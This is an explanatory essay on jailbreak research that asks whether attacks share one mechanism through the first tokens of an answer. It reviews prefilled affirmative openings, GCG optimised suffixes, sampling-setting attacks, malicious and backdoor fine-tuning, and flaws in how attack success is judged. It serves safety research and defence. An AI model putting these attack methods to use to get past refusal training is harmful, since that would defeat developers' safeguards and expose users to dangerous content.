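# Do jailbreaks share one mechanism? Affirmative openings and the first tokens of a language model's answer

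## What does it mean to say that jailbreaks share one mechanism?

A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a safety-trained language model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers have catalogued dozens of methods that seem to have little in common. One adds a string of apparent gibberish to a request, another fills the prompt with invented conversations, and another asks for a piece of fiction. But the answers often start with a few words of agreement, such as "Sure, here is", followed by the harmful content. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces several attacks to one weakness: safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer, and an attack that gets past those words meets little further resistance. The paper applies this argument to optimised suffixes, prefilling,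 repeated random sampling and malicious fine-tuning. Extending it to invented conversations and fiction would require separate evidence.

### How a model writes, and how it refuses

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole phrase is therefore a product, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write as

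p(xₙ₊₁ … xₙ₊ₕ | x₁ … xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ) × p(xₙ₊₂ | x₁ … xₙ₊₁) × … × p(xₙ₊ₕ | x₁ … xₙ₊ₕ₋₁)

where x₁ … xₙ is the text so far and h is the length of the phrase. Each token that the model has written becomes part of the input for the next, so early words can steer later ones. The user's prompt also stays in the input throughout. It can influence the two-hundredth token of an answer as well as the first.

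In a chatbot, the user's message is only part of that input. The software places it in a fixed layout, with standing instructions before it and markers, called chat template tokens, that show where the message ends and the answer begins.

Refusal training takes a base model, which only continues text, and adjusts it using example answers and ratings of its own answers until it reliably refuses harmful requests. The refusals are formulaic. When Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues call training that changes a model mainly over these opening tokens "shallow safety alignment". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a possible reason why training mainly changes these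 tokens. Models tend to continue text in the direction it has already taken, which is known as autoregressive consistency, so once a refusal has begun, the model has little left to learn from the remaining words.

### The attacks in brief

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one with public parameters) can prefill its answers. The inserted words come after the marker that opens the answer, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) argues that a model processes text in that position as its own earlier output rather than as a request to assess.

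An optimised suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to a request. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string that makes a chosen affirmative opening likely.

Many-shot priming fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that compliance looks like the pattern to follow. A role-play jailbreak asks the model to answer as a character or within a fiction, with the harmful content as part of the story. In both, the attacker edits only the prompt and doesn't have to specify how the answer begins, so it is debatable whether they fit a shared mechanism.

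### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim is that when a jailbreak succeeds, the model's answer begins with something other than a refusal. This is nearly true by definition, since an answer that only refuses contains nothing harmful. The only exceptions are the occasional answers that refuse and then supply the harmful content anyway. We therefore learn very little about what caused jailbroken answers from seeing that they start with "Sure".

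The sufficiency claim is more substantial. It holds that a compliant opening is enough to produce harm, however it got there. Zou and colleagues built their attack on this intuition, reporting that an affirmative start switches the model into a kind of "mode" in which the objectionable content follows. The claim may be true of one model and false of another, and it depends on what counts as harm. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) forced four models to start with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Outright refusals disappeared, but many answers were still incomplete or unfaithful to the request. Some stopped after restating it, and one request about planting a bomb was answered with gardening advice.

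The strongest claim is that attacks work only through the opening of the model's answer. Only this exclusivity claim would justify saying that jailbreaks share one mechanism. If it were true, suffixes, demonstrations and fictional framings would all work by getting the model to produce the same few words, and a defence that made those words harmless would stop them all. Showing that a compliant opening is sufficient for harm does not establish exclusivity. Such an opening might produce harm in half of all cases, and the rest of the prompt might raise that share further.

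### Separating the opening from what follows it

Elementary probability makes the difference precise. Let x be the request, a the attack and o the opening of the answer. Then

P(harm | x, a) = Σₒ P(o | x, a) · P(harm | x, a, o)

where the sum runs over all possible openings of a set length. P(o | x, a) is the chance that the answer starts with a given opening; call it the opening factor. P(harm | x, a, o) is the chance that an answer with that start turns out harmful; call it the continuation factor. The equation is an identity, true of every model and every attack, and proves nothing by itself. The exclusivity claim is the additional statement that the continuation factor does not depend on a:

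P(harm | x, a, o) = P(harm | x, o)

A jailbreak that changes the opening of an answer could also affect the rest directly, because the attack remains in the input while the model writes. Prefilling is the exception because it sets the opening without changing the prompt, which makes it the natural baseline for comparing the other attacks.

The length of o must be short and fixed in advance. If o covered the first 300 tokens, many openings would already contain the harmful instructions, so the continuation factor would be close to one whatever the attack, and the exclusivity claim would hold without any experiment. Choosing the cut-off after reading each answer, at the point where compliance becomes clear, causes the same problem. But a single token is too short. "I" can lead to "I cannot" or to "I can", and Zou and colleagues point out that a prompt could make "Sure" more likely simply by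 changing the subject to a joke. Five to twenty tokens is a workable range, provided that the opening does no more than restate the request.

The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that refusal openings never lead to harm, so only compliant openings contribute to the sum.

| Illustrative case | Compliant opening | Harm after a compliant opening | Harmful answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
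| No attack | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Attack A raises only the opening factor | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Attack B raises both factors | 80% | 75% | 60% |

Attack A fits the exclusivity claim exactly, but Attack B doesn't, because 20 of its 60 percentage points come from the higher continuation factor. Those 20 points still depend on a compliant opening. If an attack raised only the continuation factor, to 75%, and left compliant openings at 1%, harmful answers would rise only from 0.5% to 0.75%. So an attack can depend heavily on the first words and still get a good part of its effect from raising the continuation factor.

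The table's "compliant opening" category includes many different phrases, and an attack might make the ones that lead to fuller answers more common. The average in the middle column would then rise even though no single phrase had become more dangerous. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same opening words each time.

### Four tests

Researchers can test whether a compliant opening is sufficient by prefilling one, with no other attack, and counting how often a harmful answer follows. This measures the continuation factor. When Qi and colleagues did this, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over half as they prefilled more of a harmful answer. They also tested the reverse, giving base models a refusal opening to see whether the models would then appear safe.

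Experimenters can leave the attack in the prompt and block the compliant opening, either by starting the answer with a refusal or by suppressing the compliant phrases. If the model still gives a harmful answer, the attack has another route and the exclusivity claim fails for that attack. If the harmful answers stop, the result doesn't distinguish Attack A from Attack B, because under the example's assumption blocking reduces the success rate of both to zero. Blocking one phrase is not enough. Zhu and colleagues note that Llama 3 typically starts a compliant answer with "Here", so banning "Sure" would have little effect on it.

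The most direct test of exclusivity is to hold the opening fixed and vary the attack. The experimenter prefills the same compliant words in every run, includes the attack in only some of them, and compares the harm that follows. The harm score would be 50% with or without attack A in the prompt. It would be 75% with attack B and 50% without it, and the opening cannot explain that 25-point gap.

A related experiment suggests that the continuation factor does change. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) rewrote 313 harmful requests with 37 jailbreak methods and gave them to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers such requests without refusing, so differences in the quality of its answers had to come from something else. The methods that were best at avoiding refusals in safety-trained models tended to draw worse answers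 from Dolphin. The same pattern appeared when they applied the methods to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. Strict independence therefore looks doubtful, but mostly in a direction that hurts the attacker. An attack that made the continuation more harmful would damage the idea of a shared mechanism. The experiments also let the opening vary, so some of the lost quality may have come from changes in the first words.

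The last test is to train a model to go back to refusing after a compliant start, then check which attacks still work. An attack that stops working probably relied on the opening. One that still works may work in another way, or it may produce an opening that the new training missed, and the experimenter has to read the answers to tell which. Extra training can also change a model in ways unrelated to openings, so this test gives less direct evidence than the fixed-opening comparison.

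### How scoring by refusal phrases assumes the answer

All four tests need a way to decide whether an answer is harmful. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines jailbreaking a model as finding a prompt whose answer a judge function marks as fulfilling the harmful goal. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that count as answered, therefore depends on the judge as well as the attack.

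Many early studies counted an attack as a success if the model's answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) prints one such list, which it credits to Zou and colleagues, that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper, however, describes success as a reasonable attempt at the harmful behaviour, which may take human judgement to assess. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) describes and criticises a cruder variant that treats a word like "sure" as success and "sorry" as failure.

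Such a rule measures only the opening factor and fixes the continuation factor at 100%. In the example, it would score both Attack A and Attack B at 80%, hiding the only difference between them. It also makes the sufficiency claim true by definition, because any answer without a refusal already counts as harmful. The way the attacks were described encouraged this kind of scoring. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) describes the optimised suffix as a string that prevents a refusal message. A study that defines the attack as the removal of refusal phrases and then counts those phrases can hardly reveal a second mechanism. Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by having GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful.

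The distortion is large. Chao and colleagues compared judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The phrase rule agreed with the experts in 56.0% of cases and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the answers they considered harmless. The test set probably inflated the second figure, because a third of its items were harmless questions, and ordinary answers to those contain no refusal phrase. On 1,361 human-labelled answers, Souly and colleagues found that string matching overstated harm by 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking, at −0.394.

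In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases when scored by the phrase rule, but in 2.7% when scored by a judge model with a detailed rubric. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected answers merely translated the request back into English.

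Two other attacks in the same study may differ in their continuation factor, though the results do not establish this. Across the three models, GCG and a fiction-based attack called DeepInception each got past the phrase rule in 99 of 150 cases (66.0%). Under the rubric judge, GCG had 40 successes and DeepInception had 56. A difference in harm at the same rate of non-refusal is what we would expect if the continuation factor differed between attacks. But a second judge, a trained classifier, reversed the order, with 32 successes for GCG and none for DeepInception. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or validate the rubric judge against human labels, and the two attacks may have got through on different requests.

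The phrase rule can also count a harmful answer as a refusal. With 20 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, the attack success rate on one model was 40% by refusal phrases and 44% by the rubric, so at least one answer contained a listed phrase but was judged harmful by the rubric. The list in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* includes the words "As an", which could also begin a compliant answer written in character.

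Researchers still use the rule, mainly because it costs nothing to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) searches about 215,000 answers for 30 refusal phrases as its primary measure, and also reports a judge model's verdicts. This is defensible as long as readers remember what each number measures.

The number of attempts also matters, because many benchmarks count a request as answered if any of several attempts passes, whereas the decomposition applies to a single answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. Every request eventually succeeded under the phrase rule, half did under the rubric, and a rough manual check put the figure near 42%. In the illustrative example, a model with a 0.5% chance of harm per answer would produce at least one harmful answer in a hundred independent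 attempts about 39% of the time. An attack with many attempts can therefore look powerful compared with a single unassisted request even if it changes neither factor.

### Why judge models also disagree

Judge models are themselves language models, and they differ in what they look for. The StrongREJECT judge that Souly and colleagues built separates refusal from quality:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

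Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The formula resembles the decomposition in that it scores refusal separately from the content of the answer, and its average bias against human ratings was only 0.012. Other judges give a single overall verdict or break the request into weighted sub-questions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled answers. JADES, which uses sub-questions, agreed with people in 92.3% of cases on one dataset and 95.2% on another, and StrongREJECT came second on both. The single-verdict judge from JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 score on the first dataset, at 81.2% (F1 combines missed successes and false alarms in one figure). On the second dataset, which leaves out refusals, people had labelled more than a third of the answers it marked as successes as failures. The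 comparison may have favoured JADES, since its creators also built the first dataset.

These errors matter here because they often involve how an answer opens. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, reports that judge models often err by relying on surface cues such as "sure" and "here is a tutorial", or by misreading harmful content inside fiction. Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 answers by hand and found that three common judges never overcounted direct refusals but did overcount incomplete and unfaithful answers. On Gemma 2, a true success rate of 10% came out at nearly 40%. A judge with this weakness brings back part of the old bias because it favours answers that start affirmatively, even when nothing useful follows.

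People do not fully agree either. Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 answers for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which detects refusals in a separate step before assessing harm. Their reliability was 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two component judgements, legitimization and enablement.

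## How much of refusal training sits in the first few tokens?

Refusal training can make a model safer by lowering the opening factor, the continuation factor or both. Safety alignment is shallow when training has mostly lowered the opening factor. Qi and colleagues tested for shallow alignment in two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, by comparing the base version of each with its developer's chat version. They used 330 requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 categories of harmful use.

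### Refusal openings on base models

Qi and colleagues first prefilled refusal openings on the two base models. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
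| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's answer with a few words of refusal prevented most of the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues argue that base models have already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfill it. More explicit refusals worked better than "I apologize", probably because an apology can introduce many things besides a refusal.

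This means a developer could get most of the measured safety by changing only the first few tokens. It doesn't prove that Meta's and Google's training changed only those tokens. The judge only counted harmful answers, so a base model that wrote "I cannot" and then went off topic would have counted as safe. The trained Llama model gave no harmful answers under any of these openings, which suggests that its training added at least a little to what the base model could do.

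### What the KL divergence measures

To find out where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each trained model with its base version token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At position k of an answer it is

D_KL(k) = Σᵥ p_trained(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log [ p_trained(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ]

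where x is the request, y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The value is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge.

Suppose a base model gives a 5% chance to a token that starts a refusal and the trained model gives it 97%. If we lump all other tokens together, the divergence is about 2.8 (using natural logarithms). If the two models give some ordinary word later in the answer chances of 50% and 55%, the divergence there is only 0.005.

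The comparison requires giving both models the same text, so Qi and colleagues supplied harmful answers to the 330 requests, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards had been removed. At the first position, the input was only the request, and by the twentieth it also included nineteen tokens of a harmful answer. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

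The early peak shows that the trained model behaves very differently from its base model at the start of an answer, but much more like it once the answer already contains harmful text. The later similarity is the important finding, because a model with deep safety training should still tend to return to refusing. But there are several things we can't infer from the peak.

KL divergence measures how much a model's output probabilities differ, but not whether a change made the model safer, which is why Qi and colleagues call it a "neutral measure". A change in punctuation or tone counts as much as a change in willingness to help if it moves the probabilities by the same amount.

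Some of the peak may be unrelated to safety, because chat training changes how a model begins every answer, including harmless ones. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compared base and trained models on 100 test samples and found the largest differences over roughly the first ten tokens. A simple linear layer added to the base model reproduced almost all of the early difference but captured the later differences less well, which suggests that training also changed the later tokens, in a more complicated way.

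Bach, Nguyen and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests directly in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI-26). They counted "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. On harmful requests, the count fell from about 45 at the first positions to about 35 after the fifteenth. On harmless requests, it fell from about 30 to 25. Because the decline appears in both, refusal training can't be the only cause, though the counts were higher throughout for harmful requests. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the trained version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.

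An important change in behavior can also produce a low divergence. Suppose that, halfway through a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.01% chance of switching to a refusal at each token, and the trained model has a 1% chance. The divergence would be only about 0.04 per token, far below the opening peak. Yet over 300 tokens the trained model would switch to a refusal about 95% of the time. We therefore can't judge safety from the KL curve, and have to test what the model does when someone forces it past the opening.

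### The prefilling curve

Qi and colleagues took the same harmful answers, prefilled the first few tokens of each and let the trained Llama model continue.

| Harmful tokens prefilled | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

The model gave almost no harmful answers to the unmodified requests. Five tokens raised the share of harmful answers to 42.1%, and the next 35 added only 15 points. We would expect this pattern if most of the protection were at the very start of the answer. It is also the best evidence in the paper for the sufficiency claim, since the prompt contained no attack.

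But the curve levels off well short of 100%. Even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, 43% of the trained model's completed answers were not harmful. Some of these were probably failures of competence, since a 7-billion-parameter model can continue a harmful answer badly. Others may have been late refusals. Running the base model with the same 40 tokens would help separate the two, because it has the same knowledge but was not trained to refuse. With no prefilling, the base model produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the trained model with 40 tokens prefilled. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that training had some effect beyond the opening.

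These prefilled words came from real harmful answers, so a longer prefill, unlike a bare "Sure, here is", could contain some of the answer's substance as well as a signal of compliance. The five-token and ten-token results are therefore more useful for a claim about openings.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Bach and colleagues report 23.0% for prefilling on the same Llama-2 model, even though they forced a full target sentence. Lyu and colleagues, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, gave the model another round of ordinary refusal training and then measured 75.3% with 25 prefilled tokens and 84.3% with 100. They scored the next 50 tokens by the phrase rule, which tends to overstate harm. All three results show that a forced opening gets past much of the model's training, but none of the percentages can be assumed to hold for another model or judge.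 The result from Lyu and colleagues also shows that more ordinary refusal training does not fix the weakness.

### Varied sampling settings

Qi and colleagues explain two further attacks in the same way. In the first, taken from earlier work by Huang and colleagues, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and changes how the software picks each token. The main setting is temperature. If a model gives token i the raw score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T), so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, limit the choice to the most probable tokens.

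Suppose a model has a 99% chance of starting with a refusal and a 1% chance of starting with a particular compliant word. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the compliant word's chance to about 9%. Someone who samples repeatedly under different settings will soon get a compliant start. If refusal training affects only the first few tokens, a harmful answer may well follow.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this attack succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests and 84.3% of those in MaliciousInstruct, the set used by Huang and colleagues. The shallow account explains these rates, but they are weaker evidence for it than the prefilling curve. The sampling settings apply to every token, so they could also have prevented a refusal later in the answer. The attack also makes many attempts at each request, which would raise its success rate even against a deeply trained model. A stronger test would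 sort the sampled answers by their openings and compare how often each kind turned harmful.

### Malicious fine-tuning

The second attack changes the model itself by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before the attack, 1.5% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers on the test set were harmful. This rose to 22.4% after two gradient steps (single updates to the model's parameters), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

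Six fine-tuning steps seem far too few to teach a model how to do anything dangerous. To see what the model was learning, Qi and colleagues measured the training loss at each token, −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). The loss was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer, because the refusal-trained model gave compliant openings a tiny probability. A token with a 0.1% chance has a loss of 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a token with a 50% chance. The gradients, which determine how much each token changes the parameters, were also largest at the start. After fine-tuning, the KL divergence between the attacked model and the original was greatest over the opening tokens.

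This pattern fits the idea that the attack mostly undoes a change in the opening, after which the base model's existing abilities produce the rest of the answer. On its own, though, the pattern is only a correlation, and smaller changes later in the answers might still have made the attack work.

Qi and colleagues tested this by protecting the opening during fine-tuning. Their modified objective multiplies each token's usual gradient by a weight

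wₜ = 2σ(βₜ Δₜ), where Δₜ = log p_original(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_new(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of fine-tuning the two models are identical, so Δₜ is zero and the weight is 1. As the new model gives a training token more probability than the original did, Δₜ becomes negative and the weight shrinks towards zero. A larger βₜ makes it shrink sooner. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and only 0.1 for the rest, which left the model largely free to change everywhere except in its first five tokens.

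| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, opening protected | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Hidden trigger, with the trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

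The percentages show how many answers were harmful after fine-tuning. Keeping the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values removed most of the effect of all three attacks. It also prevented nearly all of the safety loss that came from fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless summaries, and the model still learned to summarise almost as well as it did without the constraint. This is much better evidence than the loss curves, because the experimenters limited how much the opening tokens' probabilities could change and saw harmful answers become less common.

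However, these rates are for ordinary requests. A model trained on harmful answers with its opening protected may still begin with "I cannot", and we have already seen that this start makes a harmful answer unlikely in any model. The same model could be more dangerous than before if someone forced it past those words. The experiment locates the change that matters for ordinary use but does not measure the continuation factor.

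### Why training changes so little after the opening

Developers presumably don't set out to protect only five tokens. Qi and colleagues split the probability of a whole harmful answer h after its first token:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can reduce the left side to zero by reducing the first factor to zero. The second factor can stay at one, and the model will still look perfectly safe unless someone forces its first token.

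They also argue that the training data does little to teach a model more than how to start with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model is rewarded for its own answers, and once it has learned to start with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful start that could be penalised. It therefore gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful start, which training on recovery examples is meant to provide.

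Lyu and colleagues offer a mathematical account of the same pattern, published in June 2026. They begin with autoregressive consistency, and assume that once an answer is under way the base model can predict the next token almost with certainty. For any small ε there is a position t_c such that

p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ) > 1 − ε for every t > t_c

They assume that both refusals and harmful answers continue predictably from how they begin, so that "I cannot fulfill" leads to more refusal and the first steps of a recipe lead to more of the recipe.

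The next step concerns how a model turns its raw scores into probabilities. Let Aₜ be the matrix that records how much each token's probability changes when each score changes slightly. When one token already has nearly all the probability, a small change in the scores makes almost no difference. Lyu and colleagues show that

‖Aₜ‖² < 2ε

where ‖·‖ is the size of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the scores themselves respond to the model's parameters θ by at most a constant C, then

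‖∇θ p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ)‖ < C√(2ε)

so a training step that changes the parameters barely moves the probabilities of late tokens. It follows that late tokens also contribute little to the gradient. Lyu and colleagues derive this for supervised fine-tuning on example refusals and for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Their theorem extends the result from one training step to K steps. Each step slightly weakens the model's certainty about late tokens, and the proof keeps track of how much. It concludes that

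‖p_trained(· | x, y₁ … yₜ) − p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₜ)‖ ≤ ε₂ for every t > t_c

for a chosen tolerance ε₂, as long as the learning rate η satisfies

η ≤ (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε) / (αKG)

Here G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and α is a constant that reflects how sharply the model's outputs can respond to changes in its parameters. The theorem implies that if the base model can already finish an answer once the answer has begun, training will change its predictions for the late tokens only slightly. It assumes that training succeeds in changing the opening.

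Multiplying the condition on the learning rate by KG gives a limit on the total distance the parameters can move during training. If the model's scores are about equally sensitive to the parameters at every position, that limit also restricts how much the opening can change. Requiring late probabilities to move by no more than 0.01 would then keep the early ones from moving by more than about 0.07. Real refusal training takes some openings from rare to nearly universal, so the theorem supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

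The probabilities Lyu and colleagues measured are also far from the assumed near-certainty. For 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, they recorded the probability that base models gave each next token. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this probability rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They acknowledge that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption, but note that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well.

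That is reasonable, but the substitution makes the formal result uninformative. With ε = 0.5, the bound becomes ‖Aₜ‖² < 1, which is true of every probability distribution. A token with a 50% chance still produces a gradient on the model's scores roughly half as large as that of a token with almost no chance, and an answer contains far more late tokens than early ones. An average of 0.5 may well include many near-certain tokens alongside some very uncertain ones, in which case much of the late text would indeed change the model little. It might also matter that refusals to different requests share the same first words, so their gradients add up, while the later words vary. This is a conjecture, but some additional factor like it seems necessary to explain a sharp early peak.

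Bach and colleagues describe the same concentration of gradients but explain it differently. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger signal because they have shorter chains of dependency behind them and influence every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through longer contexts. They attribute the weaker signal to position itself, whereas Lyu and colleagues' explanation implies that a late token would receive a strong signal if the model had assigned it a low probability.

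The second explanation is more plausible. During ordinary training on example answers, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) is given the correct earlier tokens at every position. The error at the two-hundredth token reaches the parameters through the same number of layers as the error at the first, so it doesn't pass through a longer chain in which it could fade. The gradients in the fine-tuning attack were also large where the loss was large, as we would expect if surprising tokens produce large gradients. But it is hard to separate the two explanations in that experiment, because the surprising tokens were also the early ones.

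Whichever explanation is right, a result from Bach and colleagues indicates that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retains some tendency to refuse after the fourth token, though it is often too weak to prevent a harmful answer. With four tokens prefilled, the model gave harmful answers in 47.5% of cases. They then lowered the score of each token the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the base and trained models' scores. This exaggerated whatever training had changed, and the rate fell to 0.2%. If training had left no trace after the fourth token, there would have been nothing to exaggerate. Their KL curve for this model fell steeply but did not reach zero, dropping from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 by the twentieth token.

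A third account starts from harm instead of predictability. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that minimises expected harm with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let hₜ be the expected harm of an answer given its first t tokens. Young proves that the part of the training gradient belonging to position t is the average of

Cov( hₜ , ∇θ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

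the covariance between expected harm and the direction in which training would adjust that token. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero. Young calls the point after which nothing can change the verdict the "harm horizon", and shows that tokens beyond it receive no signal at all. On this view shallow alignment is the best solution to the problem that developers set, and better optimisation would not make it deeper.

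The prefilling curve doesn't refute this, even though 40 tokens of a harmful answer left the outcome close to a coin toss, because Young averages over answers that the model itself writes. Once the model has learned to refuse, answers with a harmful start are so rare that they hardly affect the gradient. This is a mathematical version of Qi and colleagues' point about RLHF. The beginning of training is a harder problem for Young, because his result on where the KL divergence ends up holds when safety pressure is weak and the model is still close to its base. The base Llama model was harmful in 68.6% of cases, and someone would have to measure how far its own openings determined the outcome. If it seldom began with a refusal, much of the harm may have been decided later.

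The training data may matter as well. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (a different group from the one above) cut off the answers in preference datasets at various points and trained models on what remained. They found that the signal distinguishing preferred from rejected answers is often concentrated in the early tokens. If so, training on such data mostly teaches the model how to begin its answer, even apart from any effect of the gradients.

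### Newer models and newer training

Most of this evidence comes from small, older models. Qi and colleagues tested one version each of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, and first-generation Gemma, which Google released in early 2024. Neither has more than about 8.5 billion parameters. The later work on KL divergence and next-token probabilities extends to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are similar in size and date from 2024.

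Prefilling has been the easiest part to check on newer systems. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 50 open-weight models from six providers, including Llama 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7. They used 179 requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as successful only if two judge models agreed that the answer gave substantial help. Among the large recent models, the most effective single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for several others. The exception was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, which was more resistant to any single kind of opening, but the 23 kinds together succeeded on 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no more robust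 than smaller ones from the same family.

These rates are not comparable with the 42% and 57% for Llama-2 because Struppek and colleagues made five attempts with each kind of opening and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. If the attempts were independent, a 37% chance of harm per attempt would be enough to reach 90%. They also gave the models the same number of attempts without prefilling, and most of the large recent models refused far more often. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception. It produced at least one harmful answer for 83% of requests over 115 attempts without prefilling, so prefilling had less refusal training to get past. The study shows that forced openings still work on models released up to the end of 2025, but it doesn't measure how far into an answer their refusal training reaches.

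Two training methods from 2026 do change the KL pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before it commits to a decision token. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. This is roughly what one would expect from Young's argument, since the outcome now stays open until the decision. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering. It reports a high divergence from the base model that lasts through the reasoning and the final answer on harmful requests, with very little change on general ones. These results show that an early peak results from how developers have usually trained refusals, and that a different procedure can put the change somewhere else. For the reason Qi and colleagues gave, neither curve shows by itself that the model is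 safer.

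## Do optimised suffixes work because they aim at "Sure, here is"?

Much of the effect of refusal training is on the first few tokens of a model's answer, and GCG targets those same tokens. Its search does not optimise for the harmful content that the attacker wants, which the model is left to supply. Later studies used a similar search with different targets, which lets us check whether the opening alone explains why these attacks succeed.

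### What GCG optimises

For a request x and a suffix s, Zou and colleagues define the loss as

L(s) = −log p(o* | x, s)

where o* is the target opening, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task in the request. The loss is zero when the model is certain to write the target word for word, and a loss of 0.5 means a 61% chance. In each round, the software uses the model's gradients to guess which single-token changes to the suffix would lower the loss. It then calculates the true loss for a sample of those changes and keeps the best one. The request itself stays as it was.

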